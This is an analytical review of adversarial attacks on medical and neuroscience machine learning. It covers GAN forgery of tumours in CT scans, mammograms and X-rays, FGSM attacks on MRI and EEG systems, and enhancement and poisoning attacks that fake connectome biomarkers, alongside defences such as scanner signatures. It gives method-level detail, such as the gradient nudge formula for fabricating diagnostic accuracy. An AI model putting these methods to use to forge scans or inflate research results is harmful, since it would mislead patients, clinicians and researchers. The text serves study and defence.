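*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) presents software that adds lung cancer to CT scans or removes it. The software uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve by competing. The team trained one GAN on real lung nodules 10 to 16 mm across, large enough to suggest cancer, and another on harmless nodules under 3 mm. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan and blanks its centre. The GAN fills the gap to fit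 the surrounding tissue, and the software pastes the cube back with matching noise. Each cube is 32 voxels (3D pixels) wide, and a lung scan can contain 157 million voxels. The software therefore makes a large change to a very small part of the scan, unlike PGD, which slightly alters almost all of it.

In a blind trial, three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that any were forged. The team also ran the scans through the screening model that had won a $1 million lung cancer competition in 2017. The figures in the table are numbers of patients.

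| Scans | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | Screening model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added (30): misread as cancer | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cancer erased (30): misread as healthy | 28 | 27 | 26 | 26 |
| Unaltered, with cancer (10): read correctly | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unaltered, healthy (10): read correctly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The forgeries fooled the software in 56 of 60 patients. It still found cancer in the other four, whose tumours Mirsky and colleagues had tried to erase. Some press accounts, such as one by CDRinfo, reported a 100% success rate, repeating a mistake in the paper itself, where Mirsky and colleagues write that the model misdiagnosed every tampered patient. A Washington Post article, reposted as Ben-Gurion University's *Hospital viruses*, correctly limited the 100% claim to scans with false tumours. The widely quoted 94% success rate for erasing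 cancer should also be treated with care, because the radiologists misread 81 of 90 such cases (90%) when counted by patient and missed 95% when counted by nodule.

The radiologists agreed that a third of the patients with added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all needed follow-up. A biopsy would normally show that an added tumour was fake before cancer treatment began. Christian Dameff, an emergency doctor who studies security, told the Post something similar, but said the patient would still suffer distress and could have trouble with insurance. An erased tumour is harder to catch later, since a clear scan gives doctors little reason to order another test.

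The team then told the three radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists still took the added cancers for real in 9 of 15 readings (60%) and missed the erasures in 13 of 15 (87%). With so few readings, the percentages are rough. The warning helped with added tumours, and one radiologist noticed a pattern that gave several away. It did little for erased tumours. The radiologists reported seven erasures in total and were right about two.

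Cruder forgeries were much easier to spot. When the team automatically pasted real nodules from other patients into ten healthy scans, the radiologist who had noticed the pattern identified all ten, but also called three of ten authentic scans fake. The pasted nodules cut across airways and had the wrong noise texture. This suggests that the GAN's blending explains much of the success in the main trial, but the evidence comes from one reader who already knew what to look for.

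### Mammograms and the effect of training

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used GANs to insert cancerous tissue into mammograms or remove it. They tested the altered images on a classifier they had trained, which had an AUC of 0.82 on real images. Among the images it had originally classified correctly, its output changed for 42 of 44 with cancer removed and 209 of 319 with cancer inserted, or 69.1% overall.

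It is unclear whether the model misread the images or read them correctly, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as fooled, because the radiologists in the study judged only whether each image was real, not whether it showed cancer. The forgeries may partly be adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the network that judged the images in each GAN started as a copy of the classifier under attack. The GAN may therefore have learned patterns that particularly suit that classifier. The classifier also separated the forged "cancers" from the forged "healthy" images with an AUC of 0.94, better than on real images.

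Five breast-imaging radiologists looked at 436 images, half of them forged. They then studied 100 pairs of real and forged images, each with a picture of the difference, before judging 440 new images.

| Radiologist (years of experience) | Forgeries spotted: before → after training | Real images recognised: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
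| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Only the third radiologist clearly improved. The second spotted more forgeries but also rejected more real images, and so seems to have become more suspicious rather than more skilled. The fifth got worse at spotting forgeries. Zhou and colleagues still consider training promising, and argue that clinics could tolerate some false alarms to catch more forgeries.

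Whether radiologists could usefully check scans for tampering depends on how common forgeries are. Suppose one mammogram in 10,000 is forged, and every radiologist performs as well as the fourth did before training, spotting 71% of forgeries and rejecting 6% of real images. They would raise about 850 false alarms for each forgery they caught. A hospital could use such a check on a scan it already had reason to doubt, but could hardly use it on every scan.

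### X-rays from general-purpose image generators

In 2019 a forger needed a purpose-built network, but by 2026 researchers were making convincing X-rays with commercial chatbots. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) summarises a study that Mickael Tordjman and colleagues published in *Radiology* that March. Seventeen radiologists from six countries read 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Of these, 154 showed various body parts, with the fakes made by GPT-4o, and 110 were chest X-rays, with the fakes made by RoentGen, an open-source model specialised for generating chest X-rays.

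The radiologists first judged the quality of the GPT-4o set and gave diagnoses without knowing the study's purpose. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) said that some images were AI-generated, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

Once they knew that the set contained fakes, the radiologists sorted real from synthetic with an average accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no difference. On the RoentGen set the average was 70%. Four AI models did the same task on the GPT-4o set:

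| Model | Accuracy at telling real from synthetic X-rays |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% |

Newer models have replaced all four, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can detect. The radiologists' diagnoses, which may matter more, were about 92% accurate on both real and synthetic images, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal. The fakes therefore showed the intended findings, and a diagnostic model that detected a fracture in one would be classifying the image correctly.

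These X-rays were entirely synthetic and belonged to no patient. They could support a false injury claim, but in a hospital a doctor might notice that a fake didn't match the patient's earlier scans. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested something closer to an altered scan. They used two newer image generators to produce chest X-rays with a given disease, either from a text description alone or from the same description plus a real, normal X-ray as a starting point. Four radiologists recognised 56.1% of the text-only fakes and 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray, and wrongly called 7.6% of real images synthetic. The radiologists did not know what share of the images was synthetic, but they knew to look for fakes, so a busy radiologist who isn't looking for them would probably catch fewer.

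Detection rates vary widely with the generator and the type of scan. In a study by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams, 182 radiologists recognised 75% of 20 synthetic images, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. They caught 91% of the X-rays and 70% of the CT images, though 20 images are too few for a firm comparison.

Software might detect forgeries better than people do. To train a detector, Chen, He and colleagues (*MedForge*, 2026) made 60,000 forgeries by using ten image editors to add or remove signs of 19 conditions in real chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. But a forger can switch to a new editor, and *HexMIL* (2026), which presents another detector, notes that current detectors still struggle with forgeries from generators they were not trained on.

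### Signing the scan at capture

Another approach is to check whether the file has changed since the scanner made it, which works no matter how realistic the forgery is. The hash that Finlayson and colleagues proposed can do this, but only if the attacker cannot replace it. Someone who can rewrite a scan in the archive may also be able to compute and store a new hash.

A digital signature prevents this. The scanner uses a secret key to compute a signature from the hash of each new scan. Before a radiologist or a model reads the scan, the viewing software recomputes the hash and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. Any later change to the signed data makes the check fail, and an intruder cannot make a valid new signature without the secret key. The check would catch an inserted tumour and PGD noise equally well, provided someone added them after capture. An X-ray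 from an image generator would have no valid scanner signature.

The DICOM standard already has a place for signatures in the image file. Some PACS suppliers offered the feature in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital use it. In its briefing *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), the US health department (HHS) called signatures one of the best ways to detect this attack. It also told administrators to check that the certificates were valid and that the viewing software verified the signatures. Cost is another obstacle. Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA told the Post that many hospitals cannot afford more secure equipment, or have 20-year-old infrastructure that cannot support it.

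If only some hospitals signed their scans, an attacker could get round the check by deleting the signature. To prevent this, the software would have to treat every unsigned scan as suspect, including old scans and those from hospitals that do not sign. Legitimate edits, such as compressing a scan or removing the patient's name from the signed data, also break the signature, so whoever edits a scan has to sign the new version and keep a record linking it to the old one.

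A watermark, by contrast, is a faint signal hidden in the pixels. Tampering damages the signal, which can show where the image was changed. But the watermark also adds noise, which Mirsky and colleagues warn could interfere with diagnosis. They found no medical device that used watermarks. The *Radiology* study recommends combining invisible watermarks with a signature linked to the technologist who takes the image.

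Like a hash, a signature does not help against an adversarial patch on the lens, because the camera signs the patch along with the rest of the photograph. Malware that changes the image inside the device before the device signs it would also go undetected. Someone looking at the photograph might notice the patch. Otherwise the hospital depends on the model's resistance to patches, which a robustness test can measure.

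## Small disturbances in brain scans and EEG

A digital signature shows that nobody has altered a scan since the scanner made it, but it doesn't prevent a loose electrode from adding noise to a recording or software from rounding a number differently on another computer. Brain data go through many processing steps before they yield a diagnosis or a finding, and researchers have disturbed the data at several of these steps, using both deliberately chosen and ordinary noise.

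### Brain tumours on MRI

A segmentation model marks the pixels of a scan that belong to a tumour, which helps surgeons decide what to remove and radiotherapists where to aim. In *Stratification by Tumor Grade Groups in a Holistic Evaluation of Machine Learning* (2021), Prabhudesai, Wang and colleagues trained three versions of the U-Net, a common network for this task. They trained one on glioblastomas, which are aggressive, one on slower-growing low-grade gliomas, and one on both. They then attacked all three with FGSM at nine strengths, from ε = 0.005 to ε = 1.

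Under strong attack, all three models missed tumour tissue rather than marking healthy tissue as tumour. The glioblastoma model deteriorated most, although the three performed about equally under weak attacks. A surgeon relying on too small an outline could leave part of a glioblastoma behind. The same error may do less harm with a low-grade glioma, because doctors sometimes monitor these tumours before operating, and a later scan could reveal the missed part.

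Segmentation studies usually measure accuracy with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the model's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *RobMedNAS*, cite an earlier study in which FGSM cut the Dice coefficient of tumour-segmenting U-Nets by up to 65%. In their own experiment, they attacked a U-Net that turns a brain MRI into a synthetic CT scan, which hospitals can use to plan radiotherapy without taking a real one. At ε = 0.06, the Dice coefficient fell from 0.786 to 0.539 for bone but only from 0.970 to 0.919 for the brain. Part of that gap may come from the measure, which penalises small errors more heavily in thin structures. The test set had only seven patients.

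Prabhudesai and colleagues did not test random noise, so their results cannot show how much of the damage came from the attack's pattern rather than its size. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* compares attacks with random noise on a model that distinguishes gliomas from meningiomas, which grow in the membranes around the brain. The study standardised the scans first, so an ε of 0.05 is 5% of the standard deviation of the voxel values.

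| Disturbance | Gliomas: predictions changed | Meningiomas: predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 33.9% | 83.4% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 53.7% | 98.5% |
| Random noise, all three sizes | 0% | 0% |

The overall figure of 74.3% at ε = 0.05 does not show the difference between the two tumours. If a robustness test reported only this average, readers would not see that the model almost never kept a diagnosis of meningioma.

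### Spelling by EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes, usually on the scalp. People who cannot speak or type can use EEG to write through a brain–computer interface called a speller. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked the two main types of speller.

A P300 speller shows a grid of 36 characters and lights up its rows and columns in turn. About a third of a second after the row or column containing the wanted character lights up, the voltage in the user's EEG rises, and the speller uses that rise to identify the character. Another type of speller shows 40 characters that flicker at different frequencies, and the user's EEG contains the frequency of the character they are watching.

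Earlier attacks on EEG signals needed the whole recording to compute the change, by which time a live system would already have responded. Zhang and colleagues instead took a user's earlier recordings and computed a fixed template that an attacker could add to new signals as they arrive. For the P300 speller, they took the gradient for every training segment without a P300, in the direction that made the segment look as if it had one, and summed the gradients. The template had less than 1% of the energy of the signal it altered.

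With each row and column lit 15 times and no attack, the P300 speller identified the right character 91% of the time for one volunteer and 93% for the other. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 4% and 5%, and it produced the attacker's character 95% and 91% of the time. Random noise of the same energy left accuracy at 92% and 91%.

The results for the flicker speller were less uniform. They are averages over the eight users tested, whom the team picked from 35 because the speller worked best for them. The disturbances all had roughly the same energy.

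| Disturbance | Characters spelled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Random noise | 86% |
| A wave at one of the 40 flicker frequencies, chosen at random | 68% |
| Attack template | 22% |

The plain wave did far more harm than random noise, although nobody had optimised it against the speller, because it happened to have the form that the speller detects. The attack forced the attacker's chosen character every time for three users, but only 17% of the time for one.

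The P300 speller used logistic regression on processed features, and the flicker speller compared the EEG with reference waves. Neither used a deep network, so switching to a simpler model would not remove the problem.

The team added the templates to stored public recordings, not to a speller in use. A real attacker would need access to the signal, as well as recordings from the user or from someone similar enough for the template to transfer. They would also need precise timing against the P300 speller, because the attack quickly lost its effect when the template started late. The harm could be serious for someone with no other way to communicate. The speller could change their words, or they might give up using it and doctors might conclude that they were unable to respond.

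### Seizure detectors

In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) compared attacks and ordinary faults more directly by applying both to the same four programs that detect epileptic seizures in EEG. They used three public collections of recordings, but did not test a detector on any collection it had trained on. They subjected each remaining pairing of detector and collection to 30 ordinary disturbances, such as detached electrodes and mains hum, and six FGSM attacks.

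The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of seizures found with the share of alarms that were correct. Performance dropped materially in 32 of the 48 attack tests (67%) and in 57 of the 240 other tests (24%). The table shows the change in F1 for two detectors on the largest set of seizures.

| Disturbance | SeizureTransformer (F1 0.62 before) | EEGNet (F1 0.57 before) |
|---|---|---|
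| White noise, 10% of signal amplitude | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| FGSM, 10% of signal amplitude | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Slow noise from poor electrode contact, 200 µV | −0.52 | −0.52 |

The electrode noise did as much damage as the attack, for a reason that has little to do with how the network recognises seizures. SeizureTransformer divides each channel by its standard deviation over the recording, and only then filters out slow waves. If the EEG has standard deviation $\sigma_s$ and the noise $\sigma_n$, the network receives the EEG multiplied by

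$$g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_n^2/\sigma_s^2}}.$$

The filter removes most of the noise, but only after the EEG has shrunk. In a sample of 12 recordings, the median $g$ was 0.27, so the seizures reached the network at about a quarter of their normal amplitude. The detector found 57% of seizures in clean recordings but only 6% in the noisy ones. False alarms also fell to 4% of their usual rate, so staff would have seen few alarms and had no reason to suspect a fault.

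A $g$ of 0.27 means the noise was about 3.6 times as large as the EEG. Someone looking at the trace would probably notice that, whereas the attack changed each channel by only a tenth of its normal variation. Noise chosen by an attacker does far more damage for its size, but faults such as a drying electrode can occur without an attacker. Mohammadi and Zarei based the strength of their disturbances on general knowledge of EEG rather than on measured faults, so the 24% is not an estimate of how often detectors fail in hospitals. The 67% probably understates what an attacker could do, since FGSM takes only one step.

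The audit has too little evidence to support its conclusion that robustness was independent of accuracy on clean recordings. The rank correlation between clean F1 and the worst F1 under ordinary disturbances was 0.50 across eight pairings, which is compatible with a strong relationship or with none. The audit does show that good accuracy does not guarantee robustness. EventNet, the most accurate detector on the largest set of seizures, still lost 0.33 to electrode noise and 0.43 to FGSM.

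### Foundation models for EEG and fMRI

Developers have begun to build EEG software on public foundation models, as they have in pathology. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) asked in *SW-ProxyCE* whether an attacker who has only the public model can damage a private one built on it without querying the private model.

The attacker starts with 20 labelled recordings of each class, such as seizure and no seizure. The public model turns them into features, and the average of each class's features is its prototype. The attacker then uses the gradient to push a new recording's features away from the prototype of the correct class. The attack takes a single FGSM step, at 10% of the signal's standard deviation.

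Across 36 combinations of model, task and test design, the private models' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) fell by 22.9 percentage points. The loss depended heavily on how the developer had adapted the public model. It averaged 31.8 points when the developer had left the public model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, and 14.0 points when the developer had retrained the whole model. Retrained seizure detectors lost only about 8.6 points. Random noise usually had little effect.

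In these tests the attacker's examples came from the same experiment as the private model's training data, which makes the attack easier. When Cong and colleagues instead took the examples from one person in a different dataset, the loss on an imagined-movement task was 16.7 points, down from 20.1. Keeping the training data private would therefore help only a little.

Ordinary disturbances produce a different ranking of models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) tested six EEG foundation models but dropped one from the comparison because it had barely learned the tasks. With added white noise about three times as powerful as the signal, BrainOmni lost 6.3 points of balanced accuracy, while every other model lost at least 11.9. But when the team set a random half of the channels to zero, BrainOmni lost the most, 12.8 points. That loss shrank to 2.4 points when the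 team removed the channels from the input instead, so most of it came from the zeros themselves. A hospital could avoid much of the problem by having its software leave out dead electrodes rather than report them as zeros.

For functional MRI, *Towards a general-purpose foundation model for fMRI analysis* (2025) presents NeuroSTORM and credits large-scale pre-training with improving its robustness and reproducibility. The EEG attacks are a reason not to assume that this kind of robustness extends to noise chosen by an attacker.

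### The dispute over MRI reconstruction

An MRI scanner measures how strongly different wave patterns are present in an image of the body, and software reconstructs the image from these measurements. Taking fewer measurements shortens the scan, but then many different images fit the data. Compressed sensing, a classical method, picks an image that fits the measurements and has a simple mathematical description. A neural network instead learns from earlier scans what the image probably looks like.

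Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six such networks, four for MRI and two for CT. If $x$ is the true image, $A$ the measurement process, $y = Ax$ the data and $f$ the network, their attack looks for a small change $r$ to the image that makes

$$\|f(y + Ar) - f(y)\|$$

as large as possible. In Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, changes too faint to see produced artefacts that a doctor could mistake for anatomy. In AUTOMAP, which had learned from brain scans, the team added a small heart symbol to the image and watched it vanish from the reconstruction as the perturbation grew. Classical methods reconstructed the same altered data well, and Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically makes reconstruction unstable.

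The comparison has a weakness because the researchers computed each perturbation to attack a network, not the classical method. *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) targeted conventional methods, including compressed sensing, and found that they had considerable instabilities too. According to a review, *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, Darestani and colleagues found that the networks they tested were more robust than a classical method.

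*Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (2023), however, shows a network called MoDL producing a badly degraded image at ε = 0.02, and proposes a way to make it more stable. It is now fairly settled that small, deliberately chosen changes can disrupt both learned and classical reconstruction, and that Antun and colleagues' comparison cannot show which is safer. Which is safer probably depends on the network and on how few measurements the scanner takes. A 2025 review of prostate MRI, *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, recommends similar caution with both.

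How often real scanner noise comes close to the worst case remains an open question. Antun and colleagues acknowledged that large statistical tests might show that the artefacts are rare.

Another of their tests has more immediate consequences because it doesn't require deliberately chosen noise. They gave five of the networks more measurements than in training, which should improve the image. Only Deep MRI's images improved. One network's images stayed about the same, and the other three networks' images got worse, including those from DAGAN, a network for brain scans. Some scanners let the operator change the number of measurements for each scan, so a technologist who chose a slower scan for a better image could get a worse one.

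### Rounding errors in connectome software

Computers store most numbers to about 16 digits and round off the rest. The rounding can differ between machines and software versions, but people normally ignore these differences. In *Numerical uncertainty in analytical pipelines lead to impactful variability in brain networks*, Kiar, Chatelain and colleagues (2021) measured how rounding errors affect structural connectomes, which map the brain's physical wiring rather than its correlated activity. They repeatedly ran the analysis software on the same scans, adding random errors about the size of rounding errors to its calculations.

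With one of the two methods of adding errors, connectomes from a single scan often differed as much as connectomes from different people. The team then trained a simple classifier to predict whether people had a high or low body mass index. Depending only on which of the perturbed versions it used, its accuracy ranged from 0.520, which would look like chance, to 0.716, which would look like a publishable finding.

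This is consistent with the rule that random noise does little harm, because the rule applies to noise that is still small when it reaches the model. Here the errors entered early in a long chain of calculations, which amplified them until they were no longer small at the classifier's input. A perturbation budget on the finished connectome would not cover them, because by then the disturbance can be as large as the difference between two people.

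For research, this fragility probably matters more than attacks do. It can affect any study that uses such software, and a team that processes its data only once cannot notice it, whereas an attack requires someone with access and a motive. Rounding errors make results unreliable without biasing them towards a particular conclusion. But a researcher could inflate accuracy by running the software many times and reporting only the best result, which is much cruder than altering the connectomes and leaves the original data untouched.

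The study's results may not apply to other models, because it covers only one trait, and a stronger link between brain and behaviour might be less affected by the errors. The connectomes also kept much of what distinguishes one person from another. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.04 is chance, the score for telling people apart fell from 0.82 to no lower than 0.75. Kiar and colleagues recommend combining the results of several perturbed runs, which lets researchers measure and report the instability.

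### Attacks as a test of brain models

Neuroscientists also use adversarial examples to find out what a model has learned. An encoding model predicts how strongly a part of the brain will respond to a picture. It passes the picture through a network built for image recognition, then uses a linear regression to convert the network's features into a predicted fMRI signal. Many networks now predict these signals about equally well, so accuracy no longer helps much in choosing between them.

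In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) compared such models on scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 pictures. They defined a model's sensitivity as the largest change in the predicted response that an attack could cause by altering a picture within a fixed limit. The standard networks had nearly the same accuracy but differed widely in sensitivity. In one of them, noise that people could not see moved the predicted response to a face far outside the normal range, while the same noise with its pixels shuffled had almost no effect.

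Changes to a picture that strongly affected one standard model's predictions usually had little effect on the others'. If two models agree on ordinary pictures but respond to different hidden patterns, at least one of them must be wrong about what drives that part of the brain. Adversarially trained networks were less sensitive, and the changes needed to alter their predictions were large enough to see. The attack made the picture look more like a face to raise the predicted response of a region that responds most strongly to faces.

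McNeal and Ratan Murty take this as evidence that adversarially trained networks resemble the brain more closely. Their argument depends on the brain ignoring the faint patterns that disrupt the standard models, but nobody has measured how it responds to them. Sensitivity separates the models better than accuracy does, but that doesn't show that it ranks them by their likeness to the brain. Adversarial training may also have a drawback, since an earlier study, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models*, found that it made predictions of brain responses less accurate.

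McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, found a use for adversarial training that depends less on this assumption. Their models predicted the task a person was doing from brain activity, and the team wanted maps of the activity behind each prediction. Models with similar accuracy gave maps of very different quality. Adversarial training improved the maps without making the predictions worse, both on artificial data where the team knew the right answer and on real scans. A researcher who uses such a map to choose where to stimulate a patient's brain would have a reason to care about robustness even if no one attacked the model.

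## Brain-connectivity biomarkers broken or falsely improved

Researchers who tamper with brain-connectivity data usually have more to gain from making a model look good than from making it fail. Most of the evidence on connectomes comes from one laboratory, Dustin Scheinost's at Yale, which has demonstrated both kinds of tampering and measured how much honest mistakes can inflate accuracy.

### From a connectome to a prediction

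In the Yale studies, volunteers lie in the scanner without a task. The model's input is each person's functional connectome, which has 35,778 values for 268 brain regions. Fisher's transform spreads out the values near −1 and 1 before the model receives them. Each connectome has a label, such as a diagnosis or a test score.

To predict a label from brain connections, researchers often keep only the connections most closely related to it and fit a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of these connections. If the label is a test score, the sum is the prediction. If it is a diagnosis, the model predicts one group when the sum is above a cut-off and the other when it is below.

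Researchers usually measure accuracy by cross-validation. They split the participants into, say, ten groups, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every group has been the test group once. They count the correct predictions if the model predicts a diagnosis, and mostly report the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual values if it predicts a score.

These correlations tend to be low. Wu, Li and colleagues, in *The Challenges and Prospects of Brain-based Prediction of Behavior*, put the usual figure in large samples at 0.2 to 0.4, and *Reliability and predictability of phenotype information from functional connectivity* gives 0.1 to 0.4 for most traits in two large datasets. At 0.3, the predictions and the true scores share only about 9% of their variance. The correlations also vary widely by trait. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage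 inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, found correlations of 0.80 for age, 0.30 for a reasoning test and 0.01 for attention problems in several hundred young people.

A model that predicted attention problems or a psychiatric diagnosis well would be a major finding, which gives a dishonest researcher a motive to fake one.

### Two ways to tamper with a connectome

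*Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations*, a 2023 Yale study in *Patterns*, used four scan datasets available to other researchers. The team tampered with the connectomes in two ways.

The first was an evasion attack, in which they added noise computed to make a trained model fail. According to Wu and colleagues, whose review Scheinost co-wrote, very small changes reduced classification accuracy to 0%. The attacker has to know the model's parameters, which open science encourages researchers to publish.

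The second was an enhancement attack on models that predict a score. The team added a faint pattern to the connectomes and varied its strength with each person's score, so that a model trained on the altered data could predict the score from the pattern with almost perfect accuracy.

In both cases the original and altered data correlated at $r$ = 0.99, and the *Patterns* paper reports that the changes did not affect other analyses of the same data. That correlation sounds like a guarantee that little has changed, but it leaves a lot of room, as an invented example shows. Suppose the values in one person's connectome have a standard deviation of 0.2, and each connection also varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2. A forger picks a random pattern of pluses and minuses, one for each connection. For every patient, the forger adds 0.02 where the pattern has a plus and subtracts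 0.02 where it has a minus, and for every healthy volunteer does the reverse. Each altered connectome then correlates with its original at

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (0.02/0.2)^2}} \approx 0.995.$$

Now add up each person's values, counting them as positive or negative according to the pattern. If the connections vary independently of each other, the gap that the forger has created between the two groups, in standard deviations, is

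$$\frac{2 \times 0.02 \times 35{,}778}{0.2 \times \sqrt{35{,}778}} \approx 38.$$

A gap of four would sort about 98% of people correctly. Real connections rise and fall together, so the true gap would be smaller, but the forger has a wide margin. The correlation stays high because each value changes only slightly, while the model adds up thousands of these small changes, which all shift its output in the same direction.

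### Nudging people to the correct side

The *Patterns* method worked only for scores. In *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*, Matthew Rosenblatt, Javid Dadashkarimi and Scheinost extended it to diagnoses by using a model to select the pattern.

The linear case is the easiest to follow. Let $x$ be a person's connectome, $w$ the model's weights and $b$ a constant. The model predicts "patient" if $w \cdot x + b$ is above zero and "healthy" if it is below. The forger sets a few people aside, trains the model on everyone else, and then changes the connectomes of those who were set aside:

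$$x \leftarrow x + \lambda w \ \text{ for patients}, \qquad x \leftarrow x - \lambda w \ \text{ for healthy people},$$

where $\lambda$ controls the size of the nudge. A patient's score becomes

$$w \cdot (x + \lambda w) + b = (w \cdot x + b) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The added term is always positive, so every patient moves towards the "patient" side, and by the same reasoning every healthy person moves the other way. The forger repeats this with different people set aside until everyone has been set aside. An ordinary evasion attack uses the same gradient to push people to the wrong side.

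The changes still affect a new model trained by someone else because they are consistent. Setting a few people aside in each round hardly alters the weights $w$, so all the patients' data shift in nearly the same direction. A researcher who later receives the data will find a clear difference between the groups along that direction, even with a correct split between training and test participants.

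The main test used scans of 245 people, of whom 117 had no diagnosis, 46 had schizophrenia, 44 had bipolar disorder and 38 had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Always guessing "no diagnosis" would be right 47.8% of the time. The team altered the data, then trained new models on them with cross-validation, as a researcher unaware of the changes would. They also tried to predict self-reported sex in a second dataset of 1,126 people.

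| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four diagnostic groups | Support vector machine, logistic regression, simple neural network | about 50% | 99% |
| Four diagnostic groups | BrainNetCNN, a deep network for connectomes | 41.1% | 79.3% |
| Sex | Support vector machine | 79.4% | 100% |
| Sex | Logistic regression | 79.1% | 100% |
| Sex | Simple neural network | 76.5% | 99.9% |

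In the diagnostic task, the three simpler models had learned almost nothing useful before the attack. Their 50% accuracy was barely better than always guessing the largest group, so the forger was shifting people's data in a direction that was mostly noise. An enhancement attack can therefore make a biomarker appear even when there is no weak one to amplify.

Data altered to raise the accuracy of one of the three simpler models also raised the accuracy of the other two. A sceptic who reanalysed the data with a different standard method would therefore probably reproduce the false result.

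The team altered finished connectomes and notes that the attack may be less effective on raw scans. Preprocessing might remove some of the added pattern before it reaches the model. The team studied only functional brain imaging, so other kinds of biomedical data, with fewer features or different sample sizes, may be harder to enhance.

### Making one method beat another

A forger may want to promote the software more than the biomarker. A company could want its new network to beat the industry standard, and an academic could want a new method to look worth publishing. Enhancement that helps every model equally serves neither aim, so the Yale team looked for changes that help one model but not its rival.

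Let $g_1$ be the direction that improves the favoured model and $g_2$ the direction that improves the rival. The team kept only the part of $g_1$ at right angles to $g_2$:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2 .$$

A small step along $g_1'$ improves the favoured model's output and leaves the rival's roughly unchanged. The rival can still learn the new pattern when retrained on the altered data, so the team added an optional second term to counter this.

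A simple neural network did no better than logistic regression or a support vector machine on the original data, but beat them by up to 17 percentage points on the altered data. The correlation between the two versions was again 0.99. The team could also alter the data to make either of two neural networks score higher. BrainNetCNN scored 85.4% and the simple network 52.3% in one altered dataset, while the simple network scored 99.3% and BrainNetCNN 80.2% in another. The other network often improved too, which would make the comparison look more natural.

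Honest researchers can also wrongly claim that one method beats another. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 studies in leading journals that used cross-validation to compare models. In 204 of them (97%), the statistical test treated the results from different rounds of cross-validation as independent, which they are not, because the training groups overlap. In simulations with ten groups and no real difference between the models, such tests still found a difference 19% of the time on average, instead of the intended 5%. Repeating the cross-validation many times, as guides often recommend, raised the rate towards 100%.

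A better test would correct those errors but would not expose an enhancement attack, because the favoured model really is more accurate on the altered data.

### Poisoning, leakage and selective exclusion

Several other practices can also make a connectome model misleading, and each calls for a different check.

Enhancement attacks are most closely related to data poisoning. In *Data Poisoning Attack and Defenses in Connectome-Based Predictive Models*, Rosenblatt and Scheinost (2022) altered part of the training data so that the model misclassified a chosen subset of test participants and handled everyone else normally. This is a backdoor attack, meant to produce a model that seems sound but fails in particular cases, while an enhancement attacker wants the model to appear to succeed in every case.

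Two defences reduced the damage from poisoning without preventing it. Randomised discretisation replaces exact values with a coarser and partly random set. Leave-one-site-out ensemble detection makes use of the several sites at which large studies scan people. If only one site's data are poisoned, a model trained without that site should behave differently from the rest. This comparison would probably fail against an enhancement attack, because the forger has altered the data from every site in the same way.

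Data leakage is an error in the analysis and does not alter the data. Rosenblatt and colleagues deliberately introduced several kinds of leakage and compared the results with those of a correct analysis. The table shows the approximate correlation between predicted and actual values in the group of several hundred young people.

| Analysis | Attention problems | Reasoning test | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
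| Correct | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Connections selected using test participants too | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 20% of participants duplicated | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
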